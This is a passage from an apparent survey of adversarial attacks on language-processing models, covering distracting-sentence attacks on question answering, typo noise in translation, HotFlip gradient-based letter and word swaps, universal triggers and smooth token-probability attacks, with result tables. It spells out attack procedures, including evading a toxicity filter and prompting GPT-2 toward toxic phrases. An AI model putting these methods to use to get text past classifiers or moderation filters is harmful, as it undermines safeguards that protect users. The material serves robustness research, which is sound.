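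There are exceptions, and Kuleshov and colleagues argue that chance creates many of them. Suppose 5,000 words each appear in ten training reviews, and none is related to whether the reviewer liked the film. If half of all reviews are positive, the probability that at least eight of a word's ten reviews are positive is 5.5%. About 270 of the words will therefore look like signs of a positive review. If a classifier learns these accidental patterns, an attacker can use the words to change its prediction without changing a reader's judgment of whether the reviewer liked the film. Unlike these words, the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs also predicted the labels of new images. Kuleshov and colleagues prove their result for a simplified model of how text arises, and they assume that a trained classifier learns the accidental patterns. That assumption holds by construction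 for naive Bayes but has to be checked for a neural network.

Edits to text are also visible on the page, because each one replaces one readable mark with another. Readers may not notice, since someone who sees only "dollar rental evening" has no reason to suspect that it once said "night". But software can check for edits too. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, point out that a spelling or grammar checker could catch many of them before the text reaches the model.

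The last obstacle is that one word can change the right answer. The table shows three edits to the same sentence.

| Edit | Effect on a reader | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| "night" becomes "evening" | Reads normally | Negative |
| "I" becomes "Excellent" | Ungrammatical but understandable | Negative |
| "wouldn't" becomes "would" | Reads normally | No longer negative |

All three have an L0 size of 1, so a limit on the number of edits does not distinguish between them. But the third is not an adversarial example, because the model should change its label.

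*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) divides the difficulties of text into two problems. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and it is hard to minimise any such distance when the input has no gradient. Only the second is computational. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, the ten-word sentence has 99,990 possible single-word replacements, and a computer can try them all. Replacing two words gives about 4.5 billion possibilities, which require a more efficient search. Discreteness and the small number of positions are computational obstacles, which faster computers or better algorithms reduce.

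Edits to text are visible and can change the correct label, which complicates the definition of an adversarial example. An attacker with unlimited computing power could list every sentence within two words of the original that the network classifies as positive. The list would include "I would rent this one", and the attacker would still need a way to decide which sentences a reader would accept as the same negative review.

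### Adding words and leaving the rest alone

An attacker can preserve a text's true label by keeping the original text and adding to it, as the spammers had done. After seeing the fast gradient sign method produce gibberish, Liang and colleagues used gradients only to identify phrases that influenced the classifier. For each class, they collected the phrases that most often had large gradients in the training texts. The list for "Building" included "historic", "church" and "located". They then inserted these phrases into entries from other classes. Adding the single word "historic" to an entry about the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the classifier's prediction from "Company", with 99.7% confidence, to "Building", with 88.6%.

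When one word was not enough, they put several into a sentence or clause that a reader might accept. Sometimes they found a true fact online that contained the right words, and otherwise they made up a claim. In an entry about a light aircraft, they added that the plane had appeared in an American romantic movie, and the classifier labelled the entry "Film" with 90.2% confidence. The entry is still about an aircraft, so the correct label has not changed, but it now contains a falsehood, which may not matter to an attacker who wants to get an advertisement past a filter.

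Liang and colleagues also used misspellings and deletions. Changing "film" to "flim" changed an entry's classification from "Film" to "Company", with 99.0% confidence. They worded many of the additions by hand, which makes their examples more readable than those of Papernot and colleagues but makes the method harder to apply to thousands of texts. Three months later, *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) described an algorithm that removes, replaces or adds important words while trying to keep the sentences meaningful.

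### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, started from the problem that editing a text can make its label wrong. The closest equivalent of a faint change to an image would be a paraphrase, but they considered automatic paraphrasing too unreliable because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They instead used edits that were meant to change the meaning.

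The attacks targeted systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a stretch of its text. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions written by people. The F1 score measures how well the words of a system's answer overlap with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system returns "Elway", it scores 67 out of 100 because its answer is right but half of the name is missing. The best system at the time scored 84.7, and people scored 91.2.

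Jia and Liang distinguish two ways a model can fail. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning has not changed, like an image classifier that assigns a new label after an invisible change to the pixels. An overstable model keeps its answer when the meaning has changed. In their example, a model that relies on familiar words may treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, although only the first is evidence of where Tesla went.

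The distinction between oversensitivity and overstability applies to single sentences. When an attacker adds the sentence about Tadakatsu to a paragraph about Tesla, the model errs through overstability, because it fails to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. The error looks like oversensitivity because the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same.

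### AddSent and AddAny

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, builds a distracting sentence out of the question in four steps.

1. Change the meaning of the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with nearby words in a published set of embeddings. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
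2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one. The researchers had fixed one false answer for each of 26 types, and here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five online workers correct the grammar. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

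The first step relies on "ABC" and "NBC" having similar embeddings but naming different companies. Words with similar embeddings occur in similar contexts, but their meanings can be different or even opposite. An attacker who wants to preserve the meaning therefore cannot simply pick the word with the nearest embedding.

AddSent appends each surviving sentence to the paragraph in turn and keeps the one that gives the system its lowest score. A simpler version, AddOneSent, appends one of the surviving sentences at random, so it needs no access to the system.

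The other attack, AddAny, appends ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the expected F1 score. For a ten-word question, that means about 300 queries per pass. The search makes up to six passes and stops as soon as the system's answer has no overlap with the correct one. If it has not succeeded after three passes, it adds four new random starting points and continues from all of them. AddAny is a black-box attack, but unlike AddSent, it needs the probabilities the system gives to possible answers.

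Jia and Liang tested each attack on 1,000 questions. The table gives average F1 scores for four systems, two built on the BiDAF design and two on Match-LSTM.

| Added text | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| One random distracting sentence (AddOneSent) | 43.4 |
| The worst of up to five distracting sentences (AddSent) | 31.3 |
| Ten common words, none taken from the question on purpose (AddCommon) | 46.1 |
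| Ten words, including words from the question (AddAny) | 6.7 |

They then ran AddSent on twelve more published systems that they had not used to develop it. Across all sixteen, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust system scored 46.6.

In 96.6% of the errors under AddSent, the four systems took their answer from the added sentence. They did best when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. For the stronger BiDAF system, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly had a run of four words in common with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The systems also did better on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves few others for the false sentence to share with it. Both patterns suggest that the systems relied mostly on matching words.

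Kuleshov and colleagues suggest that attacks that append text work because of chance associations between words and labels. These associations may explain some of the drop in score that AddCommon caused with unrelated words. But AddAny, which runs the same search with the question's words allowed, lowered the score by almost 40 points more, so overlap with the question mattered a great deal.

### Did the sentences also mislead people?

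Jia and Liang gave each question to three online workers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with one random distracting sentence, and 79.5 under AddSent. The last figure overstates how much the added sentences misled people, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions. If each group of workers makes careless mistakes on 5% of questions, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of five groups will get a given question wrong that way. Only 27.3% of the new human errors under AddSent came from the added sentence.

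The researchers also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled BiDAF. Only one could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". AddAny needed too many queries to run against people. The researchers checked 100 of its word sequences and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

This is better evidence than Papernot and colleagues had for their film reviews, because it compares people and models on the same altered texts. It shows that the right answer stayed the same, but not that people failed to notice the additions. Jia and Liang did not claim that people would miss them, and a sentence about the NBC division of Central Park is odd enough to stand out in an encyclopaedia.

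### Transfer and retraining

AddSent's distracting sentences transferred well between systems. Those selected to fool a BiDAF system lowered a Match-LSTM system's score to 32.7, close to the 27.3 it scored when AddSent targeted it directly. AddAny's word sequences transferred less well. Sequences that lowered the same BiDAF system's score to 4.8 left the Match-LSTM system at 58.4. The systems share a weakness to readable sentences that resemble the question, but much of what AddAny's long search finds works against only one system.

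Jia and Liang also trained a BiDAF system on paragraphs with distracting sentences added. To save money, they did not have online workers correct these sentences. The training seemed to work until they changed the set of false answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph.

| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Training with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
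| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| New false answers, sentence placed first | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The system seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. Mądry and colleagues had found the same weakness in image networks trained only on one-step attacks. A model trained on a narrow set of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks without getting better at the task.

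Well-made distractors can still mislead much stronger models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and found that four misleading paragraphs lowered the F1 score of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by 14 points. The paper used GPT-4 itself to help write some of the material.

Irrelevant text now does little harm to average accuracy, but it can still lower accuracy substantially on some questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each benchmark. On the worst-affected tenth of questions in one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, however, its accuracy fell by 10 points, and that of the earlier GPT-5.4 fell by 26. Overall accuracy barely changed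 because other questions became easier. The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro. The filler was random, so these figures do not show how much harm an attacker could do by searching for the most harmful filler for a particular question.

### Typing errors in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, accepted that readers would see the edits. People often make typing errors and read past other people's, so a visible error can still leave the meaning clear. Belinkov and Bisk gave the example of a popular internet text, full of scrambled words, whose writer claims that letter order hardly matters as long as the first and last letters are in place. The writer credits a study at Cambridge University, but *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes that attribution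 as false. Belinkov and Bisk also cite real experiments, including one in which scrambled letters slowed reading by only 11%.

They tested systems that translate French, German and Czech into English, using four kinds of artificial error:

- swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word, so that "noise" becomes "nosie"
- shuffling all the letters except the first and last, as in "nisoe"
- shuffling all the letters, as in "iones"
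- replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "noide"

They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's editing history and from essays by language learners, and substituted a mistake for every word that had one on record. This changed about 40% of the words in the German test set, while the artificial errors changed almost every word long enough to have one.

The table gives BLEU scores for German. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human translation. Of the three systems, charCNN builds each word's representation from its letters, char2char reads and writes single letters, and Nematus uses pieces of words.

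| System | No errors | Swapped letters | All letters shuffled | Keyboard errors | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version of the scrambled text to a native speaker who had not seen the text before. The speaker translated it correctly, but the char2char system produced a sentence about the important features of Cambridge. One translator is weak evidence, and the researchers did not measure how well people read text in which every letter is out of place. The near-zero scores in that column may partly reflect text that people would also struggle to read.

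Belinkov and Bisk call these errors black-box adversarial examples, but they drew them at random, without targeting a particular system or looking at what it did. On images, random noise had been almost harmless at sizes where a chosen perturbation did severe damage. Random errors do more harm in text because the software may split a misspelled word into entirely different tokens, even though the word looks nearly the same to a reader. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that an English-to-French system split a correct English word into 1.25 tokens on average, and a word with one keyboard error into 2.71.

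A letter swap can also produce another real word, as when "trial" becomes "trail". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* uses the term "collapsing words" for words that become indistinguishable when their letters are shuffled, and counts them in a large collection of British English. The reader then has to work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence, so even spelling errors can put the right answer in doubt.

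### Repairing and learning from errors

Belinkov and Bisk tested a spelling checker as a remedy. They ran texts with real mistakes through Google Translate, then corrected the texts with Google's spelling checker, always accepting its first suggestion.

| Source language | No errors | Real mistakes | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
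| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The checker recovered less than a third of the loss in French and German and made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many possible endings, and the checker often returned a long list of them.

Another remedy was to build a model that ignores the order of letters. It represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, so "noise" and "iones" have the same representation. In French it scored 34.3 on both scrambled and unscrambled text, about eight points below charCNN's score on clean text. The design protected only against changes in letter order, and a single wrong letter in each word still brought the score down to 4.3.

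Training on errors worked better. The table shows BLEU scores for charCNN in French after training on text with different kinds of error.

| Errors in training | No errors in test | All letters shuffled | Keyboard errors | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real mistakes | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
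| A mixture of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error helped almost only against that kind. Training on the mixture protected against all three, but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points. Belinkov and Bisk examined the trained models to learn how a network that reads letters in order could cope with shuffling. After training on shuffled words, the network's filters gave nearly equal weight to every letter position, so it had learned to do something close to averaging.

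The score on real mistakes is probably too high, because the researchers took the training and test errors from the same collection and the model had already seen some of the misspellings in the test. They also examined about 40 of the real German errors and found that 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind, which may be why training on them helped so little. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used the same benchmark with another translation model and found that training on artificial errors did significantly improve translations of text with many real spelling mistakes.

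Translation models have since become much more robust to random errors. Peters and Martins used COMET, an automatic quality score, to estimate how much English-to-French translation would worsen if every word had two letters swapped. A conventional system trained only on that language pair would lose 71 points. NLLB, a large model for 202 languages, would lose 22, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only 4.5, although all three scored within about a point of one another on clean text. None of the openly available models had received special training for robustness. Size and the number of languages do not fully explain the improvement, since another multilingual model, about as large as a mid-sized version of NLLB, did nearly as badly as the conventional system.

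Translation may be less sensitive to misspellings than some other tasks, because the other words in a sentence usually show what a misspelled one should be. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites work by Gan and colleagues in which a few typing errors substantially reduced language models' performance on reasoning tasks. Random errors also give only a lower limit on the harm errors can do. An attacker with the model's gradients can look for the letter whose replacement does the most damage, as *HotFlip* did a month after Belinkov and Bisk's paper appeared.

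## Using gradients to choose letters and words, 2017 to 2021

By late 2017, an attacker could compute a gradient for every letter or word in a text but had no good way to use it to choose a replacement. Papernot and colleagues' attack on film reviews had used only the signs of the gradient and ignored how far one word was from another. That December, Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss, then chooses the swap with the highest estimate.

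### A letter swap as a vector

A classifier that reads letters receives each one as a one-hot vector. In an alphabet of a, c, r and t, the letter "a" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "t" is (0, 0, 0, 1), so changing "a" to "t" adds the vector (−1, 0, 0, 1). The classifier multiplies each one-hot vector by its table of embeddings. This multiplication works for any real numbers, not only 0 and 1, so the attacker can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry in the vector, including the zeros for letters that are not at that position.

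If *J* is the loss, the estimated change from replacing letter *p* with letter *q* at position *i* is

∂*J*/∂*x*ᵢ(*q*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*ᵢ(*p*).

This is a first-order estimate, meaning it assumes the loss keeps changing at its initial rate from one letter to the other. Here are invented derivatives for the text "cat".

| Position | a | c | r | t | Best swap | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
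| 1, now "c" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | c to r | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| 2, now "a" | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | a to t | 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 |
| 3, now "t" | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | t to r | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |

HotFlip would choose "ctt". The largest derivative in the table is 0.7, but the swap that uses it raises the estimated loss by less because it also removes a "t" that was raising the loss. If the loss was 0.22 before HotFlip's swap, the estimate afterwards is 1.12, so the probability of the right label falls from 80% to about 33%.

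The attacker gets all nine estimates from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Trying the nine swaps one by one would take nine forward passes.

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as several swaps at once. To turn "cat" into "cart", it changes the third letter from "t" to "r" and the empty fourth place to "t". It adds up the estimates for the *N* swaps and divides the total by √(2*N*), the length of the combined vector. Otherwise an insertion early in a long word could score highly just because it moves many letters.

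### Finding several edits that work together

One edit is often not enough, and the best second edit depends on the first. HotFlip uses beam search, which extends each partly edited text by one edit, keeps a fixed number of the best results, and repeats. HotFlip computes a new gradient after each edit, so the score of a three-edit sequence is the sum of three estimates, each made on the text just before that edit.

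With a beam of *b* texts and *r* edits, the gradient-based search takes about *b* · *r* forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every swap takes about *b* · *r* · *L* · *V* forward passes, where *L* is the length of the text and *V* is the size of the alphabet. For a beam of 10 texts, 5 edits, a text length of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the gradient-based search takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with 700,000 forward passes for the exact search. This reduction made it practical to attack thousands of texts, and to attack a model repeatedly while training it.

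### Fooling a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a collection of short news items labelled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Their classifier built a representation of each word from its letters, then read the words in order with an LSTM. The attack used a beam search of width 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. They barred it from turning a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that would be more likely to change the meaning.

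The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items even when the researchers counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 0.9 confidence. When they lowered that threshold to 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its edits were swaps, and it deleted letters twice as often as it inserted them. Picking one edit at a time without beam search did worse, especially at high confidence, and a black-box attack that tried random letters did worse still.

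In one news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a township in South Africa, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%). The researchers traced such changes to how the classifier represents words. After they changed "local" to "loral", the word with the closest representation was "moral", and "local" was not among the five closest. A classifier that reads whole words would treat "loral" as unknown, but one that reads letters has to represent every string, and a small change in spelling can change that representation a lot.

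The alterations affected people much less than the classifier. At least three online workers labelled each of 600 items, half of them altered to fool the classifier. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 points, so the altered items nearly always kept their topic. The experiment did not measure whether the workers noticed the typing errors, though an error like the capital P at the end of "mooP" is easy to notice.

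In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) got a similar result on comments that a classifier had labelled toxic. They trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, so that the finished attack needed no gradients. Annotators judged 89.8% of the original comments toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. The attack also worked on Perspective, Google's online service for scoring toxic comments, where it changed the label of 42% of 136 comments to uncertain or non-toxic.

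### Training on the altered news

HotFlip was fast enough to generate altered text for adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this training with training on random letter swaps and with a method that adds noise to embeddings without producing actual text. They then attacked each classifier with HotFlip, using only letter swaps.

| Training | Errors on unaltered news | Attack success rate |
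|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random letter swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random swaps gave almost no protection, just as random noise had done little to protect image classifiers. Training on HotFlip's swaps helped most and also reduced errors on ordinary news, but the attack still succeeded 69.32% of the time. To save time, the researchers had made the training examples by computing one gradient and applying all the best swaps together, while the test attack used beam search. Mądry and colleagues had found the same problem in image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. The 69.32% does not cover insertions or deletions, which the test left out.

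### The same method on whole words

HotFlip works on words as well as letters, because a word can also be represented as a one-hot vector, though over a much larger vocabulary. The search is no harder in principle, but many of the word swaps that raise the loss also change the correct label.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only under strict constraints:

- The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
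- The words must be the same part of speech.
- The attack may not replace very common words such as "the", or exchange one form of a word for another form of it.

With one or two swaps per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, the review says that "Enigma" is a good name for a film so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier mislabel the review, although it is still scathing because the praise is sarcastic.

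The fall from over 90% to 2% is not a clean comparison, since the classifiers, the texts and the number of edits all differed. But the gradient and the fast search were available in both experiments. Readers can usually correct a misspelled word, so the letter attack could use almost any swap that produced a non-word. When a whole word is replaced, readers see no error to correct, and few replacements preserve the sentence's meaning. HotFlip solved the computational half of the problem that Belinkov and Glass described. For the other half, measuring whether two sentences mean the same thing, it relied on a threshold of 0.8.

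### When the estimate misleads

A first-order estimate is most reliable over short distances, but swapping a token replaces its embedding with the new token's, which may be far away.

Suppose that the loss changes by 0.9*s* − 1.2*s*² as the embedding moves a fraction *s* of the way from the old word to the new one. The slope at the start is 0.9, so the estimate based on the gradient is 0.9*s*. A tenth of the way along, the estimate is 0.09, close to the true change of 0.078. At the new word, the estimate is 0.9 but the true change is −0.3, so the swap lowers the loss that the attacker meant to raise.

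*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) uses word swaps to lower a model's loss instead of raising it, so that nobody can usefully train on the text. Its estimates of the change in loss had the right sign but could be much too small. In one case the estimated fall was 0.0012 and the actual fall was 0.3675, about 300 times as large. In another, the estimate was 0.0379 and the actual fall was 0.4191. The attacker can tolerate errors in size as long as the best swaps still rank near the top of the list.

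In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked systems that find passages to match a search query. They ranked possible token swaps by the gradient and compared this with the ranking by true effect. The gradient's top choice was the best token 9% of the time, and its top ten included the best token 58% of the time.

The gradient ranking can also be much noisier. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for text that strongly activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When they drew candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the top ranks had more than their share of large gains. When they drew candidates from the model's own predictions instead, many helpful swaps had poor gradients. The worst-ranked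 tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. This goal differs from fooling a classifier, but the results suggest using the gradient to shortlist tokens rather than to make the final choice.

Several attacks use gradient estimates to shortlist replacements, then compute the true loss for each one. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) does this for the 50 tokens with the best estimates at each position. Gil and colleagues built a version of HotFlip that tests more candidates exactly. It needed an average of 3.2 swaps per toxic comment, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

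Another remedy is to improve the estimate by averaging gradients. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, computed gradients with several random tokens in the position they wanted to change and averaged them. They searched for prompts that would make GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continue with a given toxic phrase. For three-token phrases, the search succeeded 58% of the time with averaged gradients and 29% with a single gradient at the current token, counting only phrases for which at least one method found a prompt. They suspect that averaging helps because a single estimate gets worse with distance from the current token, but they did not test that explanation separately.

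A model's owner can also make the gradient misleading on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes models altered so that their gradients point to unimportant words. When HotFlip attacked one of these models, it tried to replace all the very common words before any important ones. A defence built this way would have the same weakness that Athalye and colleagues found in image defences, because an attacker can still find the harmful swaps by other means.

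Despite its errors, the estimate remains in use because it scores the entire vocabulary by computing only one gradient. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate to alter a model's written reasoning so that a competitor who trains a copy on that reasoning gets a worse model. Researchers also used the estimate as the basis for attacks on chat models.

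### Universal triggers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found single perturbations that changed the labels of most photographs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for the textual equivalent, a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen error when placed in front of almost any input. For a trigger *t* and a target label *l*, they solve

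minimise over *t* the average over texts *x* of loss(*t* followed by *x*, *l*).

The search starts by putting a trigger such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to rank every token in the vocabulary for each position in the trigger. It then tests the top candidates, for example 20 per position, on the true loss and keeps the best trigger. The process repeats with new batches. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small gradient step in embedding space and moving to the nearest token, but that took longer to converge.

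Their first target was an LSTM that labels sentences from film reviews. They excluded opinion words from the search, which would otherwise return words such as "amazing". The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

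The attack worked even better on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers added one word to the start of the second sentence. To find the word, they computed gradients on two models, ESIM and DA, and left a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. These are the accuracies on pairs whose correct label is entailment.

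| Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

"Nobody" is weak evidence of a fault, since a reader might also take a sentence that starts with it as a denial. "Championship" is better evidence because it has no negative meaning. The triggers also worked on the model that was not used in the search.

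Wallace and colleagues traced this to the data. The people who wrote the sentence pairs had used some words much more often in contradictions than elsewhere, and "nobody" had the strongest such association. The researchers then chose words to add by the strength of these associations instead of using gradients. Adding "tv" alone cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. These associations resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

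Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs, by an average of 8 to 19 points. To make a model answer "entailment", an attacker would probably need to make the two sentences share more words, because the models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger cannot repeat the words of every sentence it might be used with.

For reading comprehension, the researchers put a false answer inside the trigger and optimised the words around it. One trigger for "when" questions was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". Using one trigger per question type, they got a BiDAF system to return exactly the planted answer to 48.3% of "who", 46.7% of "where", 44.0% of "when" and 31.6% of "why" questions. On QANet, a system with a different design, the same triggers worked 9.4% to 21.9% of the time.

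The choice of planted answer hardly mattered, since the attack still succeeded 49.2% of the time when the researchers replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger unchanged. When they cut each question down to its first word, such as "when?", the attack succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96.0% of the time for "why". BiDAF had learned to select a date for "when" and a place for "where", and the trigger supplied one in a context that resembled that of a correct answer. Jia and Liang had exposed the same overstability with readable sentences, and here a single trigger exposed it across a whole dataset.

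*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can catch triggers like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already shown that triggers can be made to look natural and still work.

### Choosing probabilities instead of tokens

HotFlip and the trigger search both swap one token for another. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that makes gradual changes instead. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each position in the text and turns the scores into probabilities. The attacker then adjusts the scores, which can change by any amount, so ordinary gradient descent works again.

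At each position, the attack gives the model a weighted average of word embeddings. If "night" has a probability of 0.7 and "evening" 0.3, the model receives 0.7 times the embedding of "night" plus 0.3 times that of "evening". A plain average is a problem because the attack may find a mixture that fools the model when neither word does by itself.

Guo and colleagues reduced this risk with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature *T*, and then turns them into probabilities. For three tokens with noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%. At low temperatures the model therefore receives something close to a real token, chosen at random, but the result still changes smoothly with the scores. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had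 already used the same technique to train a network that generates attacks.

Because everything is now smooth, the attacker can add constraints to the quantity being minimised:

attack loss + *λ*₁ · (improbability of the text) + *λ*₂ · (1 − similarity to the original).

The attack loss is the margin between the scores of the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one, which Carlini and Wagner had used on images. A language model computes how improbable the text is. The similarity score, BERTScore, matches each token of the original to the most similar token in the new text, using representations that depend on the surrounding words. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of each constraint.

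After 100 rounds of gradient descent, the attack draws complete texts from the probabilities until one fools the model. Guo and colleagues attacked transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in which each token can use information from the others. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a transformer from Google, on news topics and on two collections of reviews. In the transfer attack, Guo and colleagues computed the probabilities on GPT-2 and used BERT only to check whether each text fooled it.

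| Dataset | No attack | White-box attack, up to 100 texts drawn | Transfer from GPT-2, up to 1,000 texts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

The transfer attack on AG News needed an average of 107 queries and used only the predicted label from each. BERT-Attack, which searches without gradients, reduced accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries and also needed the model's probabilities. A white-box attack took about 20 seconds per text.

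The method can replace tokens but not add or remove them. It also works on pieces of words, and the software that splits text into tokens may split the altered text differently. For example, the attack may choose "jui" and "cy", but the software then splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid an attack. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) later used the same relaxation to make edits that look like small changes in spelling.

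Optimizing a smooth approximation of text does not always work better than searching over real tokens with a rough gradient estimate. In Jones and colleagues' test, which required a language model to write an exact three-token phrase, Guo and colleagues' smooth method succeeded 4% of the time, against 29% for a token search that used a single gradient. Writing an exact phrase is a much stricter goal than making a classifier choose any wrong label.

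The two constraints made the altered texts more fluent. Without the language model, one altered news item contained the word "accessrage". With it, the same item said that the European Union would open accession talks with Barcelona, where the original had said Turkey. The new sentence is grammatical but changes the meaning. The label can still be correct, because the topic may still be world affairs.

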